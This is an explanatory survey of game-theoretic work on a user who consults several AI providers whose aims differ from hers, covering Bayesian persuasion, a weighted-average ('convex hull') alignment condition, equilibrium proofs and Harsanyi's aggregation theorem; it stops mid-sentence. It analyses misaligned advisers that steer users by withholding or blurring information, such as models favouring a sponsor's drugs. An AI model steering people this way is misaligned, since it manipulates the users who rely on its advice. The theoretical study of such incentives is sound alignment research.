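# Weaker-than-full alignment assumptions when several AI providers serve one user

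## One user, several AI providers: the setting and the basic terms

An AI system is aligned with its user when it pursues the user's aims. Most alignment research tries to bring a single system's aims closer to what people want. A smaller line of work uses tools from game theory and the economics of information to study a user who can consult several systems made by different companies. She may do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system, even if every system she consults is misaligned, as long as they are misaligned in suitably different ways. A condition that specifies what counts as "suitably different" is a weaker-than-full alignment assumption. It restricts the providers as a group but allows each provider's aims to differ from the user's.

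The best-known condition of this kind comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). It requires only that the user's utility (a number for how good an action is for her in given circumstances) be close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities. Other researchers assume that providers have opposed interests, or that one provider among many is aligned. All of these conditions fit in a single model.

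### What full alignment asks for

A user who relies on one aligned provider needs its developer to be able to give the model the intended aims, which training methods do not do reliably, and to intend the right aims in the first place. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults language models about diagnosis and treatment. Each model's advice tracks the patient's recovery but also favours drugs from the company that built or sponsors the model. They also cite concern that developers already train models to pull users towards the developers' own politics. Better training methods would not fix the problem of bad aims and might make it worse, because a company could use them to instil its own aims more precisely.

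A weaker alignment assumption is useful if, under it, the user gets roughly what an aligned provider would have given her, and if it can hold even when every developer has fallen short of full alignment in some way. It also should not require her to find a trustworthy provider, because there may not be one.

### The model

The doctor must choose an action $a$, here a treatment. How good each treatment is depends on the state of the world $y$, here the disease and how it would respond. Nobody observes $y$ directly. The doctor's utility $u(a,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1. There are $k$ providers, and provider $i$ has a utility $U_i(a,y)$ on the same scale. A provider may be a company or, if training has gone wrong, the AI system itself. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

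A provider's utility depends only on what the user does and on the state, not on whether she used that provider's model. In this setting, a drug company benefits just as much when a rival's chatbot persuades the doctor to prescribe the company's drug as when its own chatbot does. The payoffs exclude subscription revenue and any wish to be the adviser she picks.

The user has private information $x_A$, such as what the doctor saw when she examined the patient, and the providers have information $x_B$, such as patterns in a very large body of medical records. Everyone starts from the same prior, a probability distribution over $x_A$, $x_B$ and $y$. All the providers observe the same $x_B$, so a second provider adds no new information. It can help the user only through what it is willing to tell her or the pressure it puts on the first provider. This is a simplification, since real companies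 train on different data. It is also not an entirely cautious assumption, because any single provider could choose to tell the user everything the group knows.

Events then run in a fixed order.

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, at the same time as the others.
2. The user observes all $k$ rules and decides how she will question the models and how she will act on their answers.
3. Chance draws $x_A$, $x_B$ and $y$ from the prior. The user sees $x_A$ and the providers see $x_B$.
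4. The user holds $R$ rounds of conversation with every model, in parallel and in private.
5. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts, and everyone receives their utility.

A conversation rule specifies the probability of each possible next message, given any $x_B$ and any conversation so far. The closest real counterpart is a particular model as deployed, including its safety layer and refusal policy. The user has a conversation rule too. She might put the same question to every model, or show the most promising answer to the others for criticism. Since the conversations are private, one model's answers reach another only if she passes them on.

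The order of the first two steps matters a great deal. Game theorists call a game in which some players commit first and another responds a Stackelberg game. Collina and colleagues justify the commitment assumption by how companies release models today: training is expensive, the weights stay fixed after deployment, and users learn over time how a product behaves. Commitment also limits the kinds of manipulation that are possible. The doctor knows how often a model recommends its sponsor's drug to patients who would do better on another, and she discounts the recommendation accordingly. A provider can still steer her, but only by withholding information or making it less precise. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is less natural for AI agents that remember earlier sessions and adjust as they go. A model of cheap talk, in which messages are not binding and do not directly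 affect anyone's payoff, may fit those agents better.

The user's behaviour follows mechanically from all this. Given the rules, she picks the way of questioning that yields the highest expected utility, and after the conversations she takes the action with the highest expected utility under her updated beliefs, with some fixed way of breaking ties. This is her best response. The providers can predict it, so the real contest is among them. A set of rules $(C_1,\dots,C_k)$ is a Nash equilibrium if no provider gains by changing its own rule alone:

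$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_i(a,y)\mid C_1,\dots,C_k\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[U_i(a,y)\mid C_i',\,C_{-i}\right]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every alternative } C_i',$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for the other providers' rules and the user best-responds on both sides.

### One principal, several agents, no payments

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on others (the agents) who know more than she does and have different goals. Here the user is the principal and the providers are the agents. The standard remedy is a contract that pays agents according to results, but this model rules out such contracts, so the doctor cannot fine a provider for bad advice or reward it for good advice.

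*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what someone does: change her incentives, change what she is able to do, or change what she knows. Providers in this model can only change what the user knows. They move first and the user, who is the principal, adapts to them, whereas a principal who writes a contract moves first and the agents adapt. Her leverage is her freedom to discount, compare and ignore what the providers tell her, and they anticipate that she will use it. Without payments, their incentive to be informative has to come from their own stakes in her action and from what the other providers do.

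### Two benchmarks

To say that a user does "well" needs a standard. The more generous one is the first-best utility, which she would obtain if she had all the information herself:

$$\mathrm{OPT}=\mathbb{E}_{(x_A,x_B)}\Big[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_y\big[u(a,y)\mid x_A,x_B\big]\Big].$$

OPT is a ceiling because no conversation can give the doctor more than the evidence that exists. Even with all of that evidence she is not omniscient, and she can still be unlucky, because the evidence may not settle what the disease is.

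The other standard is the aligned-provider benchmark, the utility she would get from a single provider whose utility function is identical to hers. Such a provider would choose the conversation rule that serves her best once she responds to it:

$$V^{*}=\max_{C}\;\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,y)\mid C\right].$$

$V^*$ cannot exceed OPT, and the two are equal when one provider can communicate enough information to the user. In the simplest case, full revelation, messages are rich enough to contain $x_B$, the provider sends it, and the user works out what to do. Often the provider can send less. For example, if the doctor can describe her examination to the model, a reply that names the best treatment leaves her as well off as the complete records would.

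The benchmarks $V^*$ and OPT differ when the model can't convey enough information to the user. Suppose that exactly one of four drugs will work, each with equal probability, that the doctor's utility is 1 if she prescribes it and 0 otherwise, and that a model may answer only with a single yes or no. Even with an aligned provider, two possible answers can lead her to at most two different prescriptions, so she is right at most half the time, and $V^*$ is 1/2 while OPT is 1. Two aligned providers with one yes or no each could together identify the drug, so $V^*$, unlike OPT, is not a limit on what several providers can achieve. Ordinary text can convey enough information for most decisions, so any gap in practice is more likely to arise because the user runs out of time or attention.

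### A judge with one adviser

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory of the same name, which describes how a single misaligned provider influences its user. An informed sender commits to a rule for releasing information. The receiver, who knows the rule, sees the message, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The model above extends this to several senders, a receiver with her own information, and conversations of many rounds.

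Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the theory with a prosecutor and a judge, and Collina and colleagues add a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Both lawyers can find out whether the defendant is guilty, the judge has no private information, and each lawyer sends her one message. Payoffs in this example can exceed 1, which makes no substantive difference.

| Verdict | Defendant is | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
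|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict | innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit | guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit | innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability $p$, a conviction is worth $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ to her and an acquittal is worth $p+2(1-p)=2-p$. She convicts when $p$ is above 1/2 and, by assumption, acquits when it is exactly 1/2. With no advice, $p$ is 2/3, so she convicts everyone and her expected value is $1+2/3=5/3$. With full information, she gives the right verdict every time and gets 2. A perfectly aligned adviser would tell her the truth, so both benchmarks equal 2.

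Suppose she hears only the prosecutor. He prefers conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and she already convicts on her prior. His best rule is therefore to tell her nothing, which leaves her at 5/3.

The defence lawyer has to tell the judge something, because she convicts every defendant if he stays silent. If he always told the truth, she would acquit only the innocent third, and his expected payoff would be $\tfrac13\times 2=\tfrac23$. He can do better by reporting "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. Defendants reported as innocent are then one third of the total who are innocent and another third who are guilty, so the judge puts their probability of guilt at exactly 1/2 and acquits. The lawyer's expected payoff rises to $\tfrac13\times 2+\tfrac13\times 1=1$. If he reported "innocent" for any more guilty defendants, that probability would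 exceed 1/2 and she would convict them all.

The judge now acquits two defendants in three, though she knows that two in three are guilty, and she is not deceived about anything. Her utility is

$$\tfrac13\times 2\;(\text{innocent, acquitted})\;+\;\tfrac13\times 1\;(\text{guilty, acquitted})\;+\;\tfrac13\times 2\;(\text{guilty, convicted})\;=\;\tfrac53,$$

which is what she had without any lawyer. Kamenica and Gentzkow identify the pattern behind this. When the judge does what the adviser least wants, she is certain that it is right; when she does what he wants, he has left her exactly indifferent. Here she would lose nothing by convicting after the report "innocent" as well, and a judge who convicts after every report might as well have heard none. In their own version the prior probability of guilt is 30 per cent, the prosecutor brings the conviction rate to 60 per cent by the same method,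 and the judge again gains nothing.

A misaligned adviser can still be useful. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender does best by disclosing everything when his expected payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, that is, when he would rather she be certain one way or the other than unsure. But they also find that moving the sender's preferences closer to the receiver's can make him communicate less. A user with one provider therefore cannot assume that a somewhat better aligned model will be more informative.

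*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much a single AI adviser can help a user in a model where the state is a string of $n$ bits. The user scores a point for every bit she guesses correctly, and the AI system scores a point for every bit she guesses to be 1. The 2011 courtroom example is the one-bit case, with 1 for guilty. If the bits are statistically independent, she gains nothing over guessing from the prior, because the system can obscure each bit separately, as the prosecutor does. Correlated bits are harder to obscure, since a message about one also reveals something about another. Even then, if she could score $R_0$ from the prior alone, her score with the system is at most $(n+R_0)/2$. Since $R_0$ is at least $n/2$, this is at most 1.5 times $R_0$. The proof uses the fact that, on each bit, her point and the system's point together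 cannot exceed 1 plus the bit's true value, so a high score for the system limits hers. In a six-bit example, the ratio of her score with the system to $R_0$ reaches 39/31, about 1.26, so the true maximum for this family lies between that and 1.5. The result depends on the system being rewarded for the same answers whatever the truth. That is a harsh case, but a model that favours its sponsor's drug for every patient would come close to it.

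Adding a second adviser may not help the judge. Suppose two prosecutors advise her, both with the payoffs in the table. If both stay silent, she convicts everyone and gets 5/3. This is an equilibrium because each prosecutor already has his best possible outcome. If both disclose everything, she gets 2. This is also an equilibrium because, although both prosecutors would prefer silence, neither can keep her uninformed while the other discloses. Collina and colleagues use the same full-disclosure construction to show that their game has an equilibrium whenever full disclosure is possible and there are at least two providers. Because the construction works whatever the providers want, the existence of one good equilibrium is no evidence that a market serves its users. The theorems therefore have to bound the user's utility in every equilibrium, and two prosecutors with the same preferences don't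 meet that standard because one of their equilibria leaves the judge at 5/3.

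## The claim that a weighted average of the providers' utilities is enough

Two prosecutors can leave the judge uninformed because both are content when she convicts everyone. With a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, the two payoffs add up to the judge's own in each row of the table of verdicts: 2 + 0, 1 + 0, 0 + 1 and 0 + 2. Neither lawyer shares her aims, but any change that makes her worse off therefore makes at least one of them worse off too. Collina and colleagues generalise this, arguing that if some weighted average of the providers' utilities matches the user's, competition among the providers will serve the user about as well as an aligned provider would.

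### The convex hull condition

The providers satisfy the condition with alignment error $\varepsilon$ if there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_k\ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\sup_{a,\,y}\;\left|\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\;\right|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The weighted averages of a set of functions make up its convex hull, which gives the condition its name, though Collina and colleagues call the condition approximate market alignment. Each utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one for every combination of action and state, and so treated as a point in space. The convex hull is the region that the providers' points enclose. The user's point can lie in the middle of that region even when every provider's point is far from hers.

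The constant $c$ doesn't affect which action is better, since it adds the same number to every outcome. The ban on negative weights matters much more. Suppose the only provider wants exactly the opposite of what the user wants. A weight of −1 would reproduce the user's utility perfectly, which would be enough to predict her choices. But that provider has no reason to help her, so a condition about incentives has to exclude it.

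The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap over all actions and states, however rare. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and the guarantees below have the form "the benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$", so the guarantees are empty once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/2. A new provider can never raise $\varepsilon$, because the best average can give it a weight of zero, so market growth can only make the condition easier to meet.

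Collina and colleagues describe three ways a market might satisfy the weighted-average condition. Commercial biases may cancel, because each company favours its own product at its rivals' expense. Alternatively, every developer may aim for the user's utility but make random errors. With many independent errors, the average of the models' utilities is close to the user's, even if each model's is far from it. Or the developers may have quite different aims, varied enough that some weighted average of them matches the user's utility. The case for cancelling biases rests on how drug companies earn money. The case for random errors rests on a standard result about averages, and fails if the errors tend in the same direction. The case for diverse aims gives little reason to expect a market that meets the condition, because it offers no comparable mechanism.

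### Two drug makers

The doctor's case shows how cancellation works. Exactly one of two drugs, A and B, will work for the patient. Each drug's maker deploys a model. Half of each maker's utility comes from the patient getting the right drug, and half from the patient getting that maker's drug.

| Doctor prescribes | Drug that works | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Both makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
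| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

The last column is always the doctor's utility plus 1/2. Whatever she prescribes, exactly one of the two companies makes it, so the "own drug" halves contribute 1/2 in every row. Hence

$$u = U_A + U_B - \tfrac12 ,$$

and the condition holds with weights of 1 and 1, an offset of −1/2 and no error at all.

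These weights sum to 2, not 1. Collina and colleagues treat the sum as a matter of convenience. Their two results about fully rational users hold for any non-negative weights, and only the result for a boundedly rational user weakens as the sum grows. Being able to use a larger sum matters here because the plain average of the two makers' utilities follows the patient's recovery at only half strength. If the weights had to sum to 1, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ would be 1/4.

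An even split is a mild bias because when B is the drug that works, the maker of A gets 1/2 from either prescription and so loses nothing by being honest. If only a quarter of each maker's utility depends on the right drug being prescribed and three quarters on its own drug being prescribed, the maker of A prefers its own drug even when it fails, by 3/4 to 1/4. Neither company is close to aligned, but the condition still holds exactly, because $U_A+U_B=\tfrac12u+\tfrac34$ and so $u=2U_A+2U_B-\tfrac32$. If a share $\alpha$ of each maker's utility depends on the right drug, weights of $1/(2\alpha)$ work for any positive $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the sum is a constant that doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers, so no weights of this form exist.

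The condition tolerates severe bias as long as the biases cancel, but it is harder to meet when a drug company has no model. Suppose a third drug, C, comes from a company with no model, and the bias is again an even split. The two companies with models each lose the "own drug" half of their utility whenever the doctor prescribes C, so the sum of their utilities is biased against C, and the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1/4. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that all the relevant drug companies take part.

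### A user who picks one provider

The result with the fewest assumptions concerns the selection game, in which the user uses only one of the deployed models, as a hospital does when it tests several products and signs a contract with one vendor. She picks the model that would give her the highest expected utility by itself, with ties going to the provider listed first. As before, the providers she does not choose still receive utility from her action.

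The two heavily biased drug makers each place a quarter of their utility on the right drug being prescribed. Each drug is equally likely to work, and the doctor prescribes A if she has no information. If both companies deploy uninformative models, she always prescribes A and is right half the time. The maker of A gets $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac78$, and the maker of B gets $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18$. If the maker of B deploys a truthful model instead, the doctor chooses it and prescribes correctly every time, and each company gets $\tfrac58$. The maker of B gains by switching, so it is not an equilibrium for both companies to deploy uninformative models.

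The maker of B has an even better reply. It can deploy a model that steers the doctor to B nearly every time and is only slightly more useful to her than silence, which is enough for her to choose it. This is not an equilibrium either. The two companies' expected utilities always sum to half the doctor's expected utility plus 3/4, which is less than 5/4 unless she is always right. If the sum is less than 5/4, at least one company gets less than 5/8 and would gain by telling the truth. The doctor is therefore always right in equilibrium.

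By the general theorem, the user's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game is at least $V^*-2\varepsilon$, where $V^*$ is the aligned-provider benchmark. The proof is the same argument with weights. Let $N$ be the distribution of actions and states in some equilibrium. Let $C^*$ be the rule that an aligned provider would deploy, and let $D$ be the distribution of actions and states when the user consults a model that uses $C^*$.

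1. Suppose, to reach a contradiction, that the user gets less than $V^*-2\varepsilon$ in the equilibrium. If any provider $i$ switched to $C^*$, it would offer her $V^*$. No other provider offers more than the one she currently uses, so she would choose $i$, and the outcome would be $D$. This is true whichever provider switches.

2. In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so for every $i$
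$$\mathbb{E}_D[U_i]\le\mathbb{E}_N[U_i].$$

3. Multiply each of these inequalities by $w_i$ and add them up. The weights are not negative, so the direction of the inequality survives:
$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_i w_iU_i\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_N\Big[\sum_i w_iU_i\Big].$$

4. By the convex hull condition, the weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of $u-c$ everywhere. The left side is therefore at least $V^*-c-\varepsilon$, and the right side is at most $\mathbb{E}_N[u]-c+\varepsilon$.

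5. Put these together and cancel $c$:
$$\mathbb{E}_N[u]\ge V^*-2\varepsilon ,$$
which contradicts the supposition.

The error enters twice because the condition translates between the providers' utilities and the user's once for the equilibrium and once for the switch.

The weights appear only in the proof. Neither the user nor the providers need to know them, and nobody averages the models' answers. The user only has to judge which deployed model serves her best. Since the proof starts from an arbitrary equilibrium, the result covers even the equilibrium that is worst for her, which makes it much stronger than showing that full disclosure is one equilibrium among several. The proof relies on something close to a unanimity principle: up to the error, the providers cannot all prefer an outcome that is worse for the user than the one an aligned provider would produce.

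Step 1 relies on every provider being able to deploy $C^*$ if it wants to. A drug company that withholds information can deploy $C^*$ by disclosing that information. A developer whose training methods cannot produce an aligned model cannot deploy it, and then step 2 fails. This affects the story about random misses, in which training failures cause the misalignment. In that case, Collina and colleagues treat the trained AI systems themselves as the players. Step 1 then requires only that a misaligned system could behave like an aligned one when doing so suited its own aims, which is a weaker requirement than that its developer could have aligned it.

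The argument also assumes that providers care only about the user's action, although real companies want customers too. In this game, a fee for being chosen would help the user, because it would give a provider more reason to switch to $C^*$: by switching, the provider would also collect the fee.

Collina and colleagues also point out that the proof needs only a weaker form of the condition. The weighted sum has to track the user's utility only on average over the outcomes that can arise in an equilibrium or under $C^*$, so gaps at prescriptions no doctor would write don't matter. This may make the condition considerably easier to meet than the definition suggests, but checking the weaker version requires working out the equilibria first.

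The guarantee's value depends on how well the user could do without advice. With three equally likely drugs and one maker missing from the market, $\varepsilon$ is 1/4 and $V^*$ is 1, so she gets at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 if she guesses. For the judge, a much smaller error would make the guarantee useless. Perfect information raises her utility only from 5/3 to the maximum of 2, so $V^*-2\varepsilon$ is above what she gets by ignoring everyone only if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/6.

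### A user who consults everyone

A user who relies on one model can never do better than $V^*$, even if several models together could tell her more. In the earlier example of four drugs and yes-or-no answers, her success rate in the selection game is at most 1/2. In the original game, she consults every provider before each decision. Collina and colleagues prove the same lower bound of $V^*-2\varepsilon$ in every equilibrium of that game, but they need an additional assumption.

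The four-drug example also shows why. Suppose provider 1 currently tells the doctor nothing, and provider 2 tells her whether the right drug is one of drugs 1 and 3. An aligned provider that can give only one yes-or-no answer might tell her whether it is one of drugs 1 and 2. If provider 1 adopts that rule, she can combine the two answers and identify the drug. But if provider 2 adopts it, she loses the old answer and is right only half the time. Because the outcome depends on which provider switches, each provider's inequality in step 2 would refer to a different outcome, and their weighted sum would no longer describe the user's utility in any single outcome.

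The extra assumption rules this out. Whatever rules the providers have chosen, if one of them switches to $C^*$, the resulting distribution of actions and states must be the same whichever provider switches. Collina and colleagues call this the identical induced distribution condition. It holds whenever an aligned provider could get the user to learn the best action given all the evidence, both hers and the providers'. She then takes that action whoever told her about it, and no other message could lead her to a better one. In this case $V^*$ equals OPT, so she gets within $2\varepsilon$ of the best the evidence allows. The assumption concerns the user's problem and the length of the messages, not the providers' aims. It is fairly mild for a doctor who puts a well-defined question in ordinary text, but less so for a user whose options are hard to list or whose own observations are hard to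 put into words.

The rest of the proof barely changes. After a switch to $C^*$, the user can still ignore the other providers, so she gets at least $V^*$, and steps 2 to 5 still hold without the contradiction.

The judge with one lawyer on each side meets both conditions, because her utility is exactly the sum of theirs and either lawyer can reveal the truth in a single message. But she still gets only 5/3 if each lawyer keeps the rule that was best for him as her only adviser, which is silence for the prosecutor and partial disclosure for the defence.

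This pair of rules is not an equilibrium. The judge convicts only a third of the defendants, all of them guilty, so the prosecutor's expected payoff is $\tfrac13\times2=\tfrac23$. If he disclosed everything, she would convict all the guilty, and his payoff would double to $\tfrac23\times2=\tfrac43$. Because of the defence lawyer's partial disclosure, the judge no longer convicts automatically, so the prosecutor does better if she knows the truth than if she relies on her current beliefs.

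No other arrangement can leave her with less than 2 either. Each lawyer can secure his full-disclosure payoff by disclosing everything himself, whatever the other does. Those payoffs are 4/3 for the prosecutor and 2/3 for the defence lawyer, a total of 2. If the judge gets less than 2, the lawyers' payoffs also sum to less than 2, so at least one of them is getting less than he could secure and would switch to full disclosure. This argument doesn't apply to two prosecutors. The closest match to the judge's utility gives them both a weight of zero, which leaves $\varepsilon$ at 1/2 and guarantees her only $2-1=1$, less than the 5/3 she already gets with no advice.

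### A user who reports honestly and chooses imperfectly

The assumption that an aligned provider could teach the user exactly which action is best for her is fragile. Suppose two treatments are almost equally good and a conversation leaves her with slightly inaccurate estimates of them. A small difference in what she learned may then change her choice. This hardly affects her, but it may matter a great deal to the companies that make the drugs, and the outcome once again depends on who informed her. Collina and colleagues deal with this by changing how they model her behavior.

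First, she reports honestly. In every round she tells each provider her current expected utility for each action. Second, she chooses by quantal response, a model of imperfect choice from behavioural economics. If $\mu_a$ is her estimate for action $a$, she takes that action with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda\mu_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda\mu_{a'}}} .$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how sharply she discriminates. With $\lambda=10$ and two treatments that she values at 0.7 and 0.6, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. As $\lambda$ grows, she approaches a user who always picks the better one. Her choice now changes gradually with her estimates, so two providers who leave her with similar estimates also lead her to behave similarly. Collina and colleagues read these rules either as a description of a user with limited abilities or as a policy that a capable user chooses because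 it gives her a more robust guarantee.

Only the user follows these rules, so the providers can still mislead by omission. In the proof, each provider considers switching to an honest rule of the same kind, under which it reports its own running estimates of the user's utility from each action. The question is how much she would learn from such an exchange.

Aaronson (2004) described a protocol that brings two Bayesians' estimates to within a chosen tolerance of each other. The number of messages it needs is on the order of one over the tolerance squared, however much each of them knows. But people can agree and both be badly informed. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a minimal example in which two people each see one fair coin toss and want to know whether the tosses differ. Each puts the probability at 1/2, so they agree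 from the start and have nothing further to report, although their two observations combined would give the answer. The medical equivalent would be a drug that works only if a sign the doctor can see and a marker in the model's records are both present or both absent.

The effect on decisions can be severe. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which perfect play is worth almost the maximum, but an exchange of this kind falls well short however long it lasts. The paper also shows that agreement guarantees a certain level of utility in games of low complexity, though this guarantee weakens as the complexity grows.

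Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement brings accuracy when the two sides' information has diminishing returns, a property called information substitutes. For a given action, let $\mathrm{err}(\cdot)$ be the mean squared error of the best estimate of the user's utility from the information in the brackets. The condition is

$$\mathrm{err}(x_B)-\mathrm{err}(x_A,x_B)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(\text{nothing})-\mathrm{err}(x_A).$$

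The left side is the value of the user's information to someone who already has the providers' information, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. The inequality must hold for every action, including after any partial disclosure that narrows down what each side has seen. With the coin tosses, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails. The condition is plausible when the doctor's examination and the model's records are two noisy readings of the same disease, but not when the examination matters because of what it adds to the records, which is often why a patient sees a doctor.

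*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition. It requires only that whenever a predictor with both sides' information beats a constant guess, one side can also beat a constant guess using its own information, perhaps only slightly. The paper also shows that two Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information, whatever the prior. They can therefore still gain something from complementary information, although a linear function cannot detect the pattern in the two coin tosses.

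With information substitutes, the result for the boundedly rational user is as follows. Suppose there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $K$ rounds of conversation, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the conversation fails to reach agreement. In every equilibrium the user's expected utility falls short of OPT by at most

$$2\varepsilon\;+\;2(\eta+\delta)\;+\;\left(e^{4\lambda\eta}-1+\delta\right)\;+\;\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{\lambda},\qquad \eta=10\,\zeta^{1/3},\quad \zeta=\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal A|}{K\delta}} .$$

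Here $\zeta$ is how closely the user and an honest provider agree by the end, and $\eta$ bounds the error that remains in her estimates. The $2\varepsilon$ is the alignment error, as before. The next term is the loss from deciding on inaccurate estimates. The term with the exponential measures how far her behaviour could still depend on which provider informed her, and it replaces the identical induced distribution condition used for the fully rational user. If the weights in the convex hull condition sum to more than 1, this term grows in proportion, so heavily biased drug makers increase it. The last term is the loss from choosing imperfectly.

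The terms pull against each other. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the cost of imperfect choice but makes the user react more sharply to small errors, and the exponential punishes that quickly. Take two actions, a failure probability of 0.05, an estimation error $\eta$ of 0.1 and perfect market alignment:

| Source of loss | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment error | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions on inaccurate estimates | 0.30 | 0.30 |
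| Dependence on who informs her | 0.54 | 53.65 |
| Imperfect choice | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.53 | 54.02 |

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so a possible loss of more than 1 is no guarantee at all, and no value of $\lambda$ brings the total below 1.5. Yet even this estimation error requires an enormous conversation. An $\eta$ of 0.1 means that $\zeta$ is one millionth, and so

$$K=\frac{3\times2}{(10^{-6})^2\times0.05}=1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{rounds}.$$

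Halving the estimation error multiplies the number of rounds by 64. Reducing the total loss to 0.1 takes about $10^{28}$ rounds with the best choice of $\lambda$ and $\delta$.

With figures this large, the theorem gives no usable guarantee for a conversation of realistic length. It does establish that the loss shrinks towards $2\varepsilon$ with enough rounds, provided $\lambda$ rises slowly enough as the estimates improve. A doctor may need far fewer messages, because the figures come from a chain of worst-case bounds that must each hold for every prior satisfying the assumptions, and $K$ rounds are sufficient but not necessarily required. If a model can send its evidence or name the best treatment, one message may be enough.

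Even the constants need some caution. Frongillo and colleagues define agreement and accuracy as squared gaps averaged over all cases, but the proof for the boundedly rational user applies their bound to individual conversations. The average can be small even when a few errors are large, so the proof needs another step, which would probably raise the number of rounds again.

The user in this result is also less limited than the description suggests. She makes mistakes only in her final choice. Until then, she updates her beliefs perfectly after every message from every provider, which is the hardest part of her task. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate such a conversation, but it takes time exponential in the sixth power of one over the tolerance. The selection game is more promising in practice because it requires neither information substitutes nor long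 exchanges of estimates. Instead, users compare finished products, which they and their employers already try to do.

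## The condition restated as a test of unanimity

The convex hull condition is hard to check directly because nobody observes the weights, and showing that a market fails it would require ruling out every possible set of weights. A theorem from social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into a group preference, gives an equivalent test that doesn't involve weights. The test is to look for a change in what the user does that would leave her worse off and that no provider would oppose. Suitable weights exist if and only if there is no such change.

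### Harsanyi's theorem with the roles reversed

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. It concerns a society whose members rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, by expected utility. Society also ranks them by the expected value of its own utility function. If society finds lottery $P$ at least as good as lottery $Q$ whenever every member does, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant, and no weight is negative. The converse holds because a sum with non-negative weights cannot fall when none of its terms falls.

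Harsanyi started from a weaker premise, that society is indifferent whenever all its members are. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show that this premise alone allows negative weights, while respect for unanimous weak preference, as stated above, is equivalent to non-negative weights. A lone provider that wants the exact opposite of what the user wants therefore satisfies the indifference version, with a weight of −1, but fails the preference version.

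When the theorem is applied to AI providers, the user takes the place of society and the providers take the place of its members. An outcome is an action paired with a state. One example of a lottery is the whole pattern of diseases and prescriptions that results when a doctor follows a certain kind of advice.

Harsanyi starts from the members' utilities and uses the theorem to find society's utility, which he morally requires to respect unanimity. The doctor's utility, by contrast, is already fixed, and she owes the drug companies nothing. Whether she agrees with them when they all agree is a fact about her aims and theirs. The theorem suits this use well because the convex hull condition requires only that one given utility function be expressed in terms of other given ones. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), following Amartya Sen, point out that the theorem does no more than this and is therefore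 less assertive than the usual results of social choice theory.

Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied various other proofs. De Meyer and Mongin's proof is geometric. For each pair of lotteries, it uses a list of what the user and every provider gain by moving from one lottery to the other. Unanimity rules out any list in which the user loses and no provider does. The lists span a flat space, and the forbidden combinations fill a region with flat sides. Since the two don't meet, a plane separates them, and its coefficients, rescaled, are the weights.

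With finitely many actions and states, the same result follows from Farkas' lemma, a basic fact about linear inequalities. Either $u$ is a non-negative combination of the $U_i$ plus a constant, or there are numbers $z(a,y)$ such that

$$\sum_{a,y} z=0,\qquad \sum_{a,y} z\,U_i\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{a,y} z\,u<0 .$$

The two cases cannot both be true. In the second case, let $P$ be the positive entries of $z$, scaled to sum to 1, and let $Q$ be the absolute values of the negative entries, also scaled to sum to 1. Moving from $Q$ to $P$ makes the user worse off without making any provider worse off. Every market that fails the exact condition therefore has a concrete counterexample.

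The test has to include changes to which the providers are indifferent. Suppose two drug makers care only about selling their own drug, and each drug works for a different half of the patients. If the doctor gives every patient the wrong drug instead of the right one, each company sells as much as before, so neither objects. But no patient gets a drug that works, which is the worst outcome for the doctor. A test that covered only changes every provider wants would miss this case, because the two companies never want the same change. De Meyer and Mongin use a similar pair of opposed utilities to show that strict unanimity isn't enough when the members never agree.

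### How much the user can lose

No real market will match a user's utility exactly, so the useful question is what happens when the match is approximate. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, answers it. Let $L$ be the most the user can lose through a change that no provider opposes:

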